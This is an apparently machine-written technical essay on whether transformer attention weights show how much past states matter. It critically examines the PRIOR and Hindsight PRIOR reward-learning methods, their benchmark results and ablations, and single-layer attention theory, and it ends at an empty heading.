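# Reliability of attention weights as measures of how much past states matter

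## Attention over history, and three senses in which a past state can matter

An attention weight is a number between 0 and 1 that a neural network computes for each item in its input to set that item's share in the network's next calculation. Attention is the central operation of the transformer, a type of network. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation, and researchers now use it for many other kinds of sequence. If the input is a sentence, the items are words or parts of words. Transformers can also process the history of an agent, which is a program that acts in an environment such as a game or a robot simulator. The items are then the past steps in the record of what the agent has seen and done, and every past step receives a weight.

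People have long read attention weights as a record of how much each item mattered. Vaswani and colleagues mentioned more interpretable models as a side benefit of attention. *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (Brauwers and Frasincar, 2022) calls each weight "a direct indication of how important each feature vector is". A feature vector is the list of numbers that represents one item. Some methods for training agents rely on this reading and distribute reward according to the weights. Whether they should depends on what an attention weight is and what "mattered" means.

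In a small example, an agent waits ten steps in a corridor, picks up a key, and later opens a door, for which it receives a reward. Leaving out the walk from the key to the door, the history (the sequence of past states and actions) has twelve steps: ten in the corridor, one at the key and one at the door. This is a simplified variant of a standard test called Key-to-Door. In the version that Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) used in *Decision Transformer*, the agent starts in a room with a key, passes through an empty room and ends in a room with a door, where it gets a reward only if it picked up the key.

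### One attention head, step by step

A transformer works on vectors (lists of numbers), so each past step first becomes a vector. An attention head is the unit that computes one set of weights. *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (Phuong and Hutter, 2022) gives this computation as a five-line procedure.

The head computes a query vector $q$ from the current step, and a key vector $k_t$ and a value vector $v_t$ from each step $t$ in the history, including the current one. (The key vector is unrelated to the key that opens the door.) Each of these is the step's vector multiplied by a table of numbers, plus constants, all learned in training. The query and key vectors determine how much weight a step gets, and the value vector is what the step contributes.

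To get a score for step $t$, the head multiplies $q$ and $k_t$ entry by entry, adds up the products, and divides by $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of entries. The division is there for the sake of training: with long vectors the sums grow large, and Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large scores leave the network with almost no signal to learn from. The head then applies the softmax function, which raises $e$ (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the total. The outcome is a set of positive numbers that sum to 1. These are the attention weights $\alpha_t$, and the head's output is the average of the value vectors under those weights:

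$$\alpha_t = \frac{\exp(q \cdot k_t/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_u \exp(q \cdot k_u/\sqrt{d})}, \qquad \text{output} = \sum_t \alpha_t v_t$$

This calculation uses three steps of the example, a corridor step, the key step and the door step, with the head working at the door. The vectors are invented, and the query and key vectors have $d = 4$ entries. The query is (1, 1, 0, 2), and the key vectors are (0, 0, 1, 0) for the corridor step, (0, 0, 0, 2) for the key step and (2, 0, 1, 0) for the door step. The dot products of the query with these key vectors are 0, 4 and 2. Dividing by $\sqrt{4} = 2$ gives scores of 0, 2 and 1. Raising $e$ to these powers gives 1, 7.39 and 2.72, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each by this total gives attention weights of 0.09 for the corridor step, 0.67 for the key step and 0.24 for the door step. If the value vectors are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the output is (0.09 + 0.24,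 0.67 + 0.24), or (0.33, 0.91).

The weights are relative. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change them, and they sum to 1 even if no past step is useful for the prediction.

A real transformer has many such heads, each with its own learned tables. Heads in the same layer run in parallel, and the output of each layer is the input of the next. The original model had eight heads in each attention block and six layers in each of its two halves. A past step therefore has many attention weights, and reporting a single one requires choosing a head or averaging over several. From the second layer on, the vector at the key step's position also contains information from other steps. Models that predict forward in time mask the future by setting the scores of all later steps to minus infinity at each step, which makes their weights zero.

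The attention formula does not take into account where a step stands in the sequence. Phuong and Hutter remark that without information about position, a transformer would treat a sentence as a "bag of words". Designers therefore add to each item a vector that encodes its position. This allows ten identical corridor steps to get different weights in the first layer, where their weights would otherwise be equal. A step can also consist of more than one item. Chen and colleagues feed in three per step (the state, the action and the reward still to come), and each has its own weight.

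### World models, policies and rewards

In reinforcement learning, an agent observes its environment and acts, the environment changes, and the agent may receive a number called a reward. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick actions. A run of states and actions is a trajectory, and the sum of the rewards along it is the return. Many authors multiply later rewards by a discount factor $\gamma$, a number slightly below 1, so early rewards count for more. The goal of training is to find a policy with a high expected return.

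A world model is a learned model that predicts the next state of the environment from the history. Researchers use the term loosely. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) lists video generators and learned simulators among the things called world models, while the survey *World Models* (2026) stays closer to the core idea of an internal model of how an environment evolves and how the agent's actions affect it. This section uses the narrow sense, which Zhu writes as a probability distribution $p_\theta(o_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t)$ over the next observation, given the history $h_t$ and the current action $a_t$, where $\theta$ are the learned parameters.

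Such a model often does not need the history, because the current observation can contain everything that bears on what happens next. If the agent's view at the door includes a picture of the key in its hand, the model can predict from that view alone that the door will open, and the step where the agent picked up the key is redundant. If the view shows only the door, the model has to use that earlier step to tell that the agent has the key. Zhu adds that in an unfamiliar environment, past steps stay useful even when the agent sees everything, because they show how the environment behaves.

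Older world models compressed the past into a single running summary. *Transformer-based World Models Are Happy With 100k Interactions* (Robine, Höftmann and colleagues, 2023) replaced the summary with a transformer that has direct access to previous states, actions and rewards. This model therefore produces an attention weight for every past step as a by-product of each prediction.

### Learning a reward from preferences

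For many tasks nobody can write down a good reward function. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot scrambling an egg. Preference-based reinforcement learning instead uses people's comparisons of behaviour. In the paper's experiments, a person watched two clips of the agent, each one to two seconds long, and said which was better. A neural network learned a reward function $\hat r$ to account for the answers, and the policy trained on $\hat r$ while new comparisons came in.

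The link between rewards and answers is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for estimating scores from pairwise comparisons. It gives the probability that a person prefers trajectory 1 to trajectory 2 as

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat r(s^1_t, a^1_t)}{\exp \sum_t \hat r(s^1_t, a^1_t) + \exp \sum_t \hat r(s^2_t, a^2_t)}$$

where $s^1_t$ and $a^1_t$ are the state and action at step $t$ of trajectory 1. Divide through by the numerator and this becomes $1/(1 + \exp(R_2 - R_1))$, the form in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), with $R_1$ and $R_2$ as the two returns. Equal returns give a probability of 0.5, a lead of 1 gives 0.73 and a lead of 3 gives 0.95. Christiano and colleagues compare it to chess ratings, where the difference in points between two players estimates who will win. Training adjusts $\hat r$ until these probabilities fit the recorded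 answers as well as possible. The set-up is still standard: *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) starts from the same formula, and *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) uses it alongside a variant for ranking more than two clips.

The problem is that the formula uses only the two sums. Suppose a person prefers the twelve-step success to a failure in which the agent waits eleven steps in the corridor, never picks up the key and finds the door shut. The following four reward functions fit that preference equally well.

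| | Each corridor step | Picking up the key | Door opens | Door stays shut | Return of success | Return of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | ½ | ½ | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| D | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −10 | −11 |

In every row the success leads by 1, so all four predict the preference with probability 0.73, but they are quite different as instructions to an agent. Under B, the agent can take the key and ignore the door. Under D, it only has to get out of the corridor, so running straight at the locked door would be enough.

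More comparisons can help. For example, comparing a clip of the agent picking up the key with a clip of it waiting would distinguish A from B. But *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves that no amount of data can distinguish them if people compare only whole trajectories. Potential shaping adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for each move from state $s$ to state $s'$, where $\Phi$ is any function that assigns a number to each state, with 0 for states that end the episode and one common value for all starting states. Along a trajectory, the added terms cancel in pairs, leaving the same constant for every trajectory, so every comparison has the same result as before.

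Suppose we apply this to row A, with $\gamma = 1$ for easy arithmetic and $\Phi = 1$ whenever the agent holds the key. Picking up the key now earns 1, opening the door earns 1 − 1 = 0, and ending the episode with the key unused earns −1. These are the rewards in row B plus a penalty for not using the key. The whole reward has moved from the door to the key without changing any preference between complete trajectories.

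Potential shaping also leaves the best policy unchanged, so either version would work equally well for an agent trained to perfection in the same environment. Other ambiguities are more serious. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) describes small environments in which two reward functions yield the same preferences but different best actions. One source of the problem is chance. If we know only that someone ranks a jackpot above a small prize, and the small prize above nothing, we can't tell whether they would choose a coin flip for the jackpot over a guaranteed small prize.

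Skalse and colleagues show that comparisons between all possible trajectory fragments, including comparisons of a single move with no move, determine the reward of every possible move. The proof assumes unlimited data from people whose errors follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly. Real comparisons are few, and Christiano and colleagues found it helpful to assume that one answer in ten is random.

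With few comparisons, more than one reward function can fit the data. In *Hindsight Priors for Reward Learning from Human Preferences*, Verma and Metcalf (2024) point out that choosing among them is arbitrary without further information, and that a learned reward function can get the returns right while distributing the reward wrongly across the steps. They therefore use a prior, an assumption made in advance about which steps deserve reward, which they derive from the attention weights of a world model.

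### Visitation, prediction and reward

A prior of that kind assumes that attention weights say which past states mattered, and "mattered" can mean at least three things.

State visitation is how often a state occurs, either in one history or on average under a policy. In the example, the corridor accounts for ten of the twelve steps, or 83 per cent, and the key and the door account for 8 per cent each. Counting visits requires no model, and the counts would be the same if the door had no lock.

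Predictive importance is how much a model's prediction changes when a past state is removed or altered. If the key step is deleted from the history, a good world model should switch from predicting an open door to predicting a shut one, provided nothing in the current view reveals the key. Deleting one of the ten corridor steps should hardly change that prediction. A state's importance also depends on which prediction is being made. Halfway through the wait, the model only has to predict more corridor, so the key is not yet relevant and the latest corridor step may be the only one that matters.

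Reward importance is how much a state contributes to the return, or to a person's judgement of the trajectory. It is the hardest of the three to define. The agent receives the reward at the door, so if we count reward only where it is received, all of it belongs to the door. But the agent gets the reward only because it picked up the key. Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, treat the credit of an action as its influence on an outcome, which would favour the key. They also say they have no definitive answer to what credit should be.

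Tracing that influence is also hard in practice. Chen and colleagues trained agents on 10,000 random Key-to-Door episodes. A method that passes value estimates back through the episode succeeded 13.3 per cent of the time, compared with 94.6 per cent for their transformer and 95.1 per cent for imitating only the successful episodes. Both of the more successful methods learned with each episode's outcome already known.

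A person may judge the clip by something other than the door or the key. If someone finds the ten idle steps in the corridor annoying, a reward function that fits their answers should penalize waiting, as row D does.

A past state can also have predictive importance without having reward importance. If a lamp in the corridor blinks in a fixed rhythm, a world model must use the time of its last blink to predict the next image. The steps when the lamp blinked therefore have predictive importance, but they have no bearing on the return.

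The attention formula alone does not show which of the three senses, if any, an attention weight measures. It defines the weight as a step's share in one head's average of value vectors, and it includes no count of visits, no test of what happens when a step is missing, and no reward. Training might still push the weights towards one of the three, since it shapes the query and key vectors to improve predictions, but it can also produce attention sinks, which are positions that receive large weights regardless of their content. The difference affects where a method that assigns reward by attention would send it. Weights that follow visitation would send most of the reward to the corridor, while weights that follow predictive importance would send it to the key in one version of the task and to the blinking lamp in another.

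## Using a world model's attention to set the size of rewards

Verma and Metcalf developed two methods that use a world model's attention weights to set rewards, based on different ideas of which states matter. Their 2022 paper, *Symbol Guided Hindsight Priors for Reward Learning from Human Preferences*, introduced PRIOR ("PRIor Over Rewards"), which they designed to favour states that the agent visits often. Their 2024 method, Hindsight PRIOR, favours states that help to predict what comes next. Both methods keep the usual preference loss, which training reduces to fit the reward function to people's answers, and add a second loss that ties the rewards within a clip to the attention weights.

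### PRIOR and frequently visited states

Verma and Metcalf presented PRIOR at a NeurIPS 2022 workshop. They define important states as those the agent visits often under its policy. Counting visits is hard when there are very many states, so they use attention instead. They justify this by saying that the weight on a past state correlates with how often states occur together, but they report no measurement of that correlation.

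The world model in PRIOR has one layer and one attention head, so each past state has exactly one attention weight. The model takes every state in a clip except the last and predicts the last. The weights $\alpha_t$ from this single prediction then enter the loss

$$L_r = D_{KL}\big(\alpha \,\|\, p\big) = \sum_t \alpha_t \ln\frac{\alpha_t}{p_t}, \qquad p_t = \frac{\exp \hat r_t}{\sum_u \exp \hat r_u}$$

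where $\hat r_t$ is the learned reward at step $t$. The shares $p_t$ come from applying the softmax function to the rewards in the clip. $D_{KL}$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of shares is from another and is zero only when the two are equal.

If a clip has three steps with weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and all three steps have the same reward, the softmax gives each step a share of one third and the loss is 0.069. The loss is zero when the first reward exceeds the second by ln(0.5/0.3) = 0.51 and the second exceeds the third by ln(0.3/0.2) = 0.41. Rewards of 1, 0.49 and 0.08 therefore give zero loss, and so do rewards of −0.05, −0.56 and −0.97, because adding the same number to every reward doesn't change the softmax.

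In the negative set, the step with the most attention has the reward of the smallest magnitude, −0.05. This differs from the effect that Verma and Metcalf describe, in which the prior encourages the magnitude of a state's reward to be proportional to the state's contribution to the prediction. The loss determines the order of the steps, from highest reward to lowest, and the gaps between them. PRIOR keeps every reward between −1 and 1, so no gap can exceed 2. If one weight is more than $e^2$ (about 7.4) times another, no permitted rewards match the ratio.

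If attention did follow visits, the highest reward would go to whatever the current policy does most often, such as waiting in the corridor. Verma and Metcalf saw a related problem, which is that a clip may win a comparison just because the other clip went badly, and its states should not get more reward for that. To address this, they added another term, the proxy-labelling prior. A separate transformer takes both clips and predicts which one the person preferred. Each step's importance is the gradient of that prediction, or how much the prediction would shift if the step changed slightly. A further Kullback-Leibler loss ties the rewards across the two clips to these gradients, with negative values for every step of the clip the model predicts will lose.

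PRIOR's results depend on both the attention term and the proxy-labelling prior, which learns from the preference labels and does not use attention weights as scores. Verma and Metcalf do not report how the attention term performs alone.

The test used an 8 × 8 board on which the agent starts in the top left corner and should reach the bottom right corner quickly. A program, rather than a person, compared the clips and preferred the one with the lower average distance to the goal. A good reward function for this task is negative in every cell and lower the further the cell is from the goal. The baseline was PEBBLE, a 2021 method in which the agent first explores without feedback and later relabels its stored experience whenever the reward function changes.

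After 40 comparisons of eight-step clips, PRIOR produced such a reward function and a policy that reached the goal. PEBBLE needed 96 comparisons. After 40, its rewards fell with distance from the goal but were positive everywhere. With clips of three or five steps, neither method succeeded.

Much of this difference comes from the sign of the rewards, which can't be determined from the comparisons. Adding 1 to every reward adds 8 to the return of every eight-step clip, so the Bradley-Terry probabilities stay the same. The two priors don't change either, since both apply a softmax to the rewards. An all-negative reward function therefore has the same loss as one made all-positive by adding a constant, provided both fit in the permitted range. PRIOR's negative rewards must come from another part of the setup, perhaps the network's starting values or the limits on its output.

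Verma and Metcalf suspected that PEBBLE had trouble with the sign of the rewards, so they ran a second test in which every reward had to lie between −1 and 0. Both methods then found the best policy. On a measure of distance from the true reward function, PRIOR scored 0.54 and PEBBLE 0.82, where lower is closer. In this fairer comparison, the priors gave a more accurate reward function but no better policy. Verma and Metcalf don't state how many times they repeated either test.

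PRIOR learned rewards closer to the true ones when its world model received a simplified description of each state than when it received the exact cell. This is also hard to reconcile with the idea that PRIOR works by finding individual important states. The description consists of eight true-or-false values, which Verma and Metcalf call symbols, one for each edge and corner of the board. All eight are false for the 36 cells away from the edges, so the world model receives the same description for all of these cells. A one-layer model can give identical descriptions different weights only because of their positions in the clip.

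### Hindsight PRIOR and predictive states

In their 2024 ICLR paper, Verma and Metcalf no longer mention visitation. They argue that people judging a clip pay attention only to the steps they need for the judgement, that these steps best summarize the clip, and that the steps that best summarize it also best predict the future. On their account, a world model's attention weights pick out these predictive steps, so a step with a large weight probably influenced the person's answer and should carry more of the reward.

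Each step in this reasoning is an assumption. Verma and Metcalf name one of them as a limitation, noting that states important to the world model may not be important to a given person, and that people may differ on which states are important.

The method works in a loop:

1. The agent explores, first at random and then with a bonus of its own for exploring, and stores what happens. The world model trains on this store.
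2. A teacher compares pairs of 50-step clips from the store.
3. For each of these clips, the world model takes in one state and action at a time. After the last one, the method reads off the weight that each layer gives to every state and every action in the clip.
4. For each step, the method adds the weight on the state to the weight on the action and averages the sum over the layers. The result is $\alpha_t$.
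5. The current reward function gives a reward for each step, and their sum is the predicted return $\hat G$. The target for step $t$ is $\alpha_t \hat G$.
6. The reward function trains on the preference loss plus $\lambda$ times the prior loss, which is the average squared difference between rewards and targets:

$$L_{\text{prior}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \big(\hat r_t - \alpha_t \hat G\big)^2$$

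7. The policy trains on the new rewards and collects more experience. The world model updates on it every 2,000 steps.

The constant $\lambda$ brings the two losses to a similar scale. Verma and Metcalf set it to 1,000 for one group of tasks and 5 for the other. They use the world model by Robine and colleagues but remove its reward prediction, because the reward function is still changing while the world model trains.

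Suppose the world model has two layers, with weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 in one and 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 in the other. The average weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If the current rewards are 2, 3 and 5, the predicted return is 10 and the targets are 5, 3 and 2. The differences are −3, 0 and 3, which gives a prior loss of (9 + 0 + 9)/3 = 6. The targets also add up to 10, so replacing the rewards with them changes neither the return nor the fit to the preferences. The design is attractive because the preference loss determines the returns, and the prior loss selects among the many ways of dividing each return over the steps, such as the four reward functions in the corridor example.

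When the return is negative, the two methods order the steps differently. The table gives the rewards at which each prior loss is zero. It leaves out PRIOR's limits of −1 and 1 so that the returns can be equal.

| Attention weight of the step | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindsight PRIOR, return +10 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Hindsight PRIOR, return −10 | −5 | −3 | −2 |
| PRIOR, return +10 | 3.81 | 3.30 | 2.89 |
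| PRIOR, return −10 | −2.86 | −3.37 | −3.77 |

In a clip with return −10, the step with the most attention gets the lowest reward under Hindsight PRIOR and the highest under PRIOR. The 2024 Hindsight PRIOR rule fits the idea of importance better, since a decisive mistake is important too. But it gives every target in a clip the same sign as the return, so if the agent does something useful and then something harmful, the clip's targets are still all positive or all negative, whatever the attention weights are.

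The rule also gives the same event different targets in different clips, because the attention weight depends on the rest of the clip. If picking up the key has a weight of 0.5 in one clip and 0.1 in another, and both clips have a return of 10, its targets are 5 and 1. The learned reward depends only on the state and the action, so it can only fit a single value between them.

These weights are also hard to read as predictive importance because they all come from one prediction, that of the state right after the clip. A step could be essential for predicting the middle of the clip and still get little or no weight. Verma and Metcalf gave the model the simulator's description of the state instead of images. In tasks like theirs, this description and the current action determine the next state almost completely, so earlier steps should have hardly any predictive importance. Weights that matched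 predictive importance exactly would put almost the whole return on the last step of every clip, which would make a poor reward function. If Hindsight PRIOR works, that is probably because its attention weights are spread more widely than predictive importance in this strict sense.

### Results on simulated robots

Verma and Metcalf tested Hindsight PRIOR on nine simulated tasks. Six are from MetaWorld, in which a robot arm does things such as opening windows and pressing buttons. Three are from the DeepMind Control suite (DMC), in which a simulated body walks or runs. A program gave the feedback instead of people. It always preferred the clip with the higher return under the task's hand-written reward, and it made 100 to 10,000 comparisons depending on the task.

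The baselines were PEBBLE and three methods that extend it. SURF adds guessed labels for pairs of clips that nobody has compared. RUNE sends the agent to explore where the reward is uncertain, and MRN takes the policy's performance into account when it updates the reward function. Hindsight PRIOR is PEBBLE with the attention-based loss added, so comparing it with PEBBLE isolates the effect of that loss.

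Verma and Metcalf scored each policy by dividing its success rate (in MetaWorld) or return (in DMC) by that of a policy trained directly on the true reward, then averaging this ratio over the whole of training. A method that learns faster therefore scores higher, even if all methods end at the same level. On Door Open, for instance, Hindsight PRIOR reached 100 per cent success after about 350,000 steps, compared with about 550,000 for a baseline. The scores below are averages over five runs with different random seeds.

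| Task | PEBBLE | MRN | RUNE | SURF | Hindsight PRIOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweep Into | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.69 |
| Window Open | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Drawer Open | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Door Unlock | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Button Press | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Door Open | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| **MetaWorld average** | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.66 |
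| Cheetah Run | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.51 |
| Walker Walk | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Quadruped Walk | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| **DMC average** | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.59 |

Verma and Metcalf claim in their abstract that the method recovers on average 20 per cent more reward on MetaWorld and 15 per cent more on DMC, although the MetaWorld scores measure success, not reward. These figures match the gains over the mean of the four baselines, which is 0.55 on MetaWorld and 0.51 on DMC. The gains on MetaWorld and DMC are 18 and 7 per cent respectively over the best baseline, and 18 and 23 per cent over PEBBLE alone.

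Hindsight PRIOR scores lower than two baselines on one task each, SURF on Walker Walk (0.60 to 0.66) and PEBBLE on Quadruped Walk (0.65 to 0.66). Verma and Metcalf write that their method matches or exceeds the baselines on all tasks, which does not fit the Walker Walk score. Its lead over SURF on DMC comes almost entirely from Cheetah Run. On MetaWorld, Hindsight PRIOR has the highest score on all six tasks, but 60 per cent of its total lead over PEBBLE comes from Window Open and Sweep Into.

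Verma and Metcalf report that their gains over every baseline are statistically significant in paired t-tests, but don't say what they paired. Their t and p values fit tests on eight pairs for MetaWorld and nine for DMC, which match neither the number of tasks (six and three) nor the number of tasks multiplied by seeds (30 and 15). A paired t-test on the task scores in the table gives p = 0.014 for the lead over PEBBLE on MetaWorld and p = 0.22 on DMC. The MetaWorld gain therefore looks solid for this set of tasks, but three tasks are too few to say much about DMC.

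Hindsight PRIOR maintained its performance when the clips were 200 steps long instead of 50. Adding SURF's guessed labels did not meaningfully improve its performance.

### What the ablations isolate

The most useful ablation (a test that removes or replaces one part of a method to see what it contributes) replaced the attention weights with uniform weights, so that every step of a clip had the same target, $\hat G/T$. Agents with this version did about as well as with PEBBLE, or slightly better, but worse than with Hindsight PRIOR. Redistribution alone therefore doesn't explain the gain, which needs uneven weights.

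A uniform prior may also have barely changed the rewards. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, plotted the rewards that a standard reward model learned from preferences alone and found them almost flat within each clip. They suggest that the preference loss has little left to correct once the better clip has the higher return, so most states end up with similar, average rewards. If PEBBLE's rewards were also nearly flat, pulling them towards their average would have changed them little. Any uneven prior would have changed them more, whether or not it favoured the right steps.

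In a second ablation, Verma and Metcalf tested whether the gain comes merely from giving the reward function some knowledge of how the environment behaves. They replaced the prior loss with a bisimulation loss, which trains the reward network to represent two states similarly if they have similar rewards and lead to similar next states. This version did better than PEBBLE, though only marginally according to the appendix, and worse than Hindsight PRIOR. The result is evidence against the simplest form of the alternative explanation, but it covers only one way of teaching a reward network about the environment.

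Verma and Metcalf also tested the effect of teacher mistakes by reversing 10, 20 or 40 per cent of the preferences on Window Open. Hindsight PRIOR did better than PEBBLE at every error rate, and with 20 per cent errors it still beat PEBBLE trained without errors. The effect is large, but it comes from one of the two MetaWorld tasks on which the method already had a big lead. It is also weak evidence about whether the weights fall on the right steps. Wrong labels cannot corrupt the attention weights, because the weights do not depend on the preference labels. The same is true of uniform weights, and Verma and Metcalf do not report how uniform weights performed with wrong labels.

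When $\lambda$ was so large that the prior loss swamped the preference loss, the agent learned nothing. Verma and Metcalf conclude that focusing the reward on important states is not sufficient without preferences. In an appendix they add that the targets are not specific to the task but do contain information about critical states. The failure cannot support that second claim, because the agent would have failed even if the weights had identified the critical states perfectly. The prior loss on a clip is zero whenever the rewards are any multiple of the attention weights. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, rewards of 5, 3 and 2 give zero loss, and so do −5, −3 and −2, or three zeros. The loss therefore does not distinguish a good clip from a bad one.

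The last variant has a misleading description. Verma and Metcalf wanted to know whether stronger contrasts between the weights would help, and they present the variant as amplifying the attention. It first rescales the weights in a clip so that the smallest becomes 0 and the largest becomes 1, and then applies a softmax:

$$\hat\alpha_t = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{\alpha_t - \alpha_{\min}}{\alpha_{\max} - \alpha_{\min}}\right)$$

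The largest result is always $e^1/e^0 = e$, or about 2.72, times the smallest, whatever the ratio was before. Weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 sharpen slightly to 0.53, 0.27 and 0.20, because their original ratio was 2.5. Weights of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 flatten to 0.58, 0.21 and 0.21. The flattening increases with the length of the clip. In a clip of 50 steps, where uniform weights would be 0.02, a single weight of 0.51 drops to 0.053 and the other 49 rise from 0.01 to 0.019.

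The variant performed about as well as the original, and Verma and Metcalf conclude that there is no need to discourage uniform weights explicitly. The interpretation depends on how the original weights were distributed, which they do not report. If the weights were nearly equal, the variant sharpened them without improving performance. If a few steps dominated, it flattened them without reducing performance, which would mean that the exact sizes of the weights hardly matter and that perhaps only their order does.

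### Missing controls and a later test

The uniform ablation removes both the unevenness of the weights and any information about which steps matter. Shuffling the weights, by assigning 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to the three steps at random, would separate the two. If shuffled weights worked as well as the originals, the gain would come from uneven rewards in general. A fixed rule that gives later steps more weight would be another easy control, since it needs no world model.

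Verma and Metcalf also did not compare attention with other importance scores from the same world model. One is the gradient of the prediction with respect to each step, which they had used two years earlier in the proxy-labelling prior. Another is the change in the prediction when a step is removed, which tests predictive importance directly. The 2024 argument is about predictive steps, so it implies that removal scores should work at least as well as attention weights.

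The simplest check would have been to correlate the attention weights with each step's true contribution to the return. This would have required no further training, and the true contributions were available because a program with a known reward function produced all the preferences. Verma and Metcalf instead inspected attention maps by eye, including one from the game Montezuma's Revenge, and judged that the states with high attention overlapped with those that mattered for the task. In the abstract, they call importance in the world model's predictions a strong proxy for a state's contribution to a preference. But in the appendix, they state that they do not expect attention to align with a person's reward function, because people can have arbitrary preferences that the world model has no information about.

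The use of a program instead of human judges matters for the same reason. The argument for the method starts from the selective attention of human judges, but the program had no selective attention. It added up the rewards of all 50 steps and compared the totals. The gains therefore could not have come from a match between the model's attention and a person's.

Gao and colleagues later tested Hindsight PRIOR's redistribution loss, but replaced the attention weights with weights that measure how closely each step resembles a step in an expert's demonstration. They used three MetaWorld tasks (Sweep, Handle Pull Side and Dial Turn) and trained the agent offline, on a fixed set of recorded experience. With 100 comparisons, average success across the three tasks was 34.9 per cent with the redistribution loss and 34.8 per cent with the preference loss alone. With 200, the averages were 36.0 and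 31.5 per cent. The redistribution loss helped on two of the tasks and hurt on the third, and the standard deviations across five seeds were between 10 and 14 percentage points, so even the second difference could be noise.

Gao and colleagues also put the same weights directly into the Bradley-Terry formula, so that each clip's score became a weighted sum of its rewards. Success then rose to between 46 and 75 per cent on the same three tasks. They suspect that the redistribution loss conflicts with the preference loss. Their experiments used different weights from Hindsight PRIOR, did not let the agent collect new experience, and had far fewer comparisons than most of the 2024 MetaWorld tests. Even so, if the same weights can bring almost no gain in one formula and a large gain in another, then Hindsight PRIOR's scores reflect its loss as well as its attention weights, and they are weak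 evidence about the attention weights alone.

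## Does attention follow how often a state was visited?

PRIOR depends on the claim that attention weights reflect how often a state was visited. This is partly true in the simplest kind of transformer, and the formula for the weights shows which part.

### Visit counts in a single layer

Suppose a model has one layer, one attention head and no information about position. The query vector then depends only on the current state, and each key vector depends only on the state at that step, so two visits to the same state get the same weight. Let $z_{ik}$ be the score of state $k$ when the current state is $i$, and let $N_k$ be the number of times $k$ occurs in the history. Adding up the weights of all visits to $k$ gives its total attention:

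$$A_k = \frac{N_k\, e^{z_{ik}}}{\sum_l N_l\, e^{z_{il}}}$$

The total attention a state receives is its visit count times the exponential of its score, divided by the sum of these products over all states. If all scores are equal, each state's share of the attention equals its share of the visits. Unequal scores can outweigh the counts. In the corridor example, the single key step gets as much attention as all ten corridor steps together if its score is ln 10 (about 2.3) higher than theirs.

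In *Scan and Snap*, Tian, Wang and colleagues (2023) use this formula, with probabilities in place of counts, to study how training changes the weights. *Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs* (2026) starts from a similar single-layer model with one learned score per symbol.

Ildiz, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *From Self-Attention to Markov Models*, connect such a layer to Markov chains. A Markov chain is a random process in which the next state depends only on the current one, with a fixed probability $\pi_{ij}$ of moving from state $i$ to state $j$. In their context-conditioned Markov chain, each of these base probabilities is multiplied by $m_j$, the share of the history that state $j$ takes up, and the results are rescaled to sum to 1:

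$$P(\text{next} = j \mid \text{history}) = \frac{m_j\, \pi_{ij}}{\sum_l m_l\, \pi_{il}}$$

They prove that for any base chain without zero probabilities, exactly one setting of the attention parameters produces these predictions for every history, ignoring parameter changes that don't affect the output. Conversely, every setting corresponds to some base chain, whose probabilities are the softmax of the scores over all states.

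The theorem requires strong assumptions, namely that the value vectors are the state vectors themselves, that no state vector is a combination of the others, and that the output layer recovers the total attention on each state exactly. These assumptions are needed only to turn attention into predictions, and the count-times-score formula holds without them. The resulting layer would be a poor world model because it can never predict a state that is missing from the history.

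Ildiz and colleagues illustrate their chain with the history 1, 2, 1. Suppose the base probabilities of moving from state 1 to states 1, 2 and 3 are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 (invented numbers).

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Base probability | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Visits × base probability | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Total attention | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0 |
| Attention per visit | 0.22 | 0.56 | – |

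State 2 gets more attention than state 1, although the agent visited state 1 twice and state 2 once.

The visit count has a large effect when the layer's own predictions become part of its history. Suppose a chain has two states, and the base probability of moving to state 2 is one third from either state. An ordinary Markov chain would spend a third of its time in state 2. Ildiz and colleagues prove that in their chain the expected share of state 2 after $t$ steps eventually falls below $1/\sqrt{t}$, a bound that equals 1 per cent at 10,000 steps. Each visit to state 1 makes further visits to it more likely. Visit counts from such a generated history would therefore be a poor guide to the base chain.

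### The count drops out of the reward target

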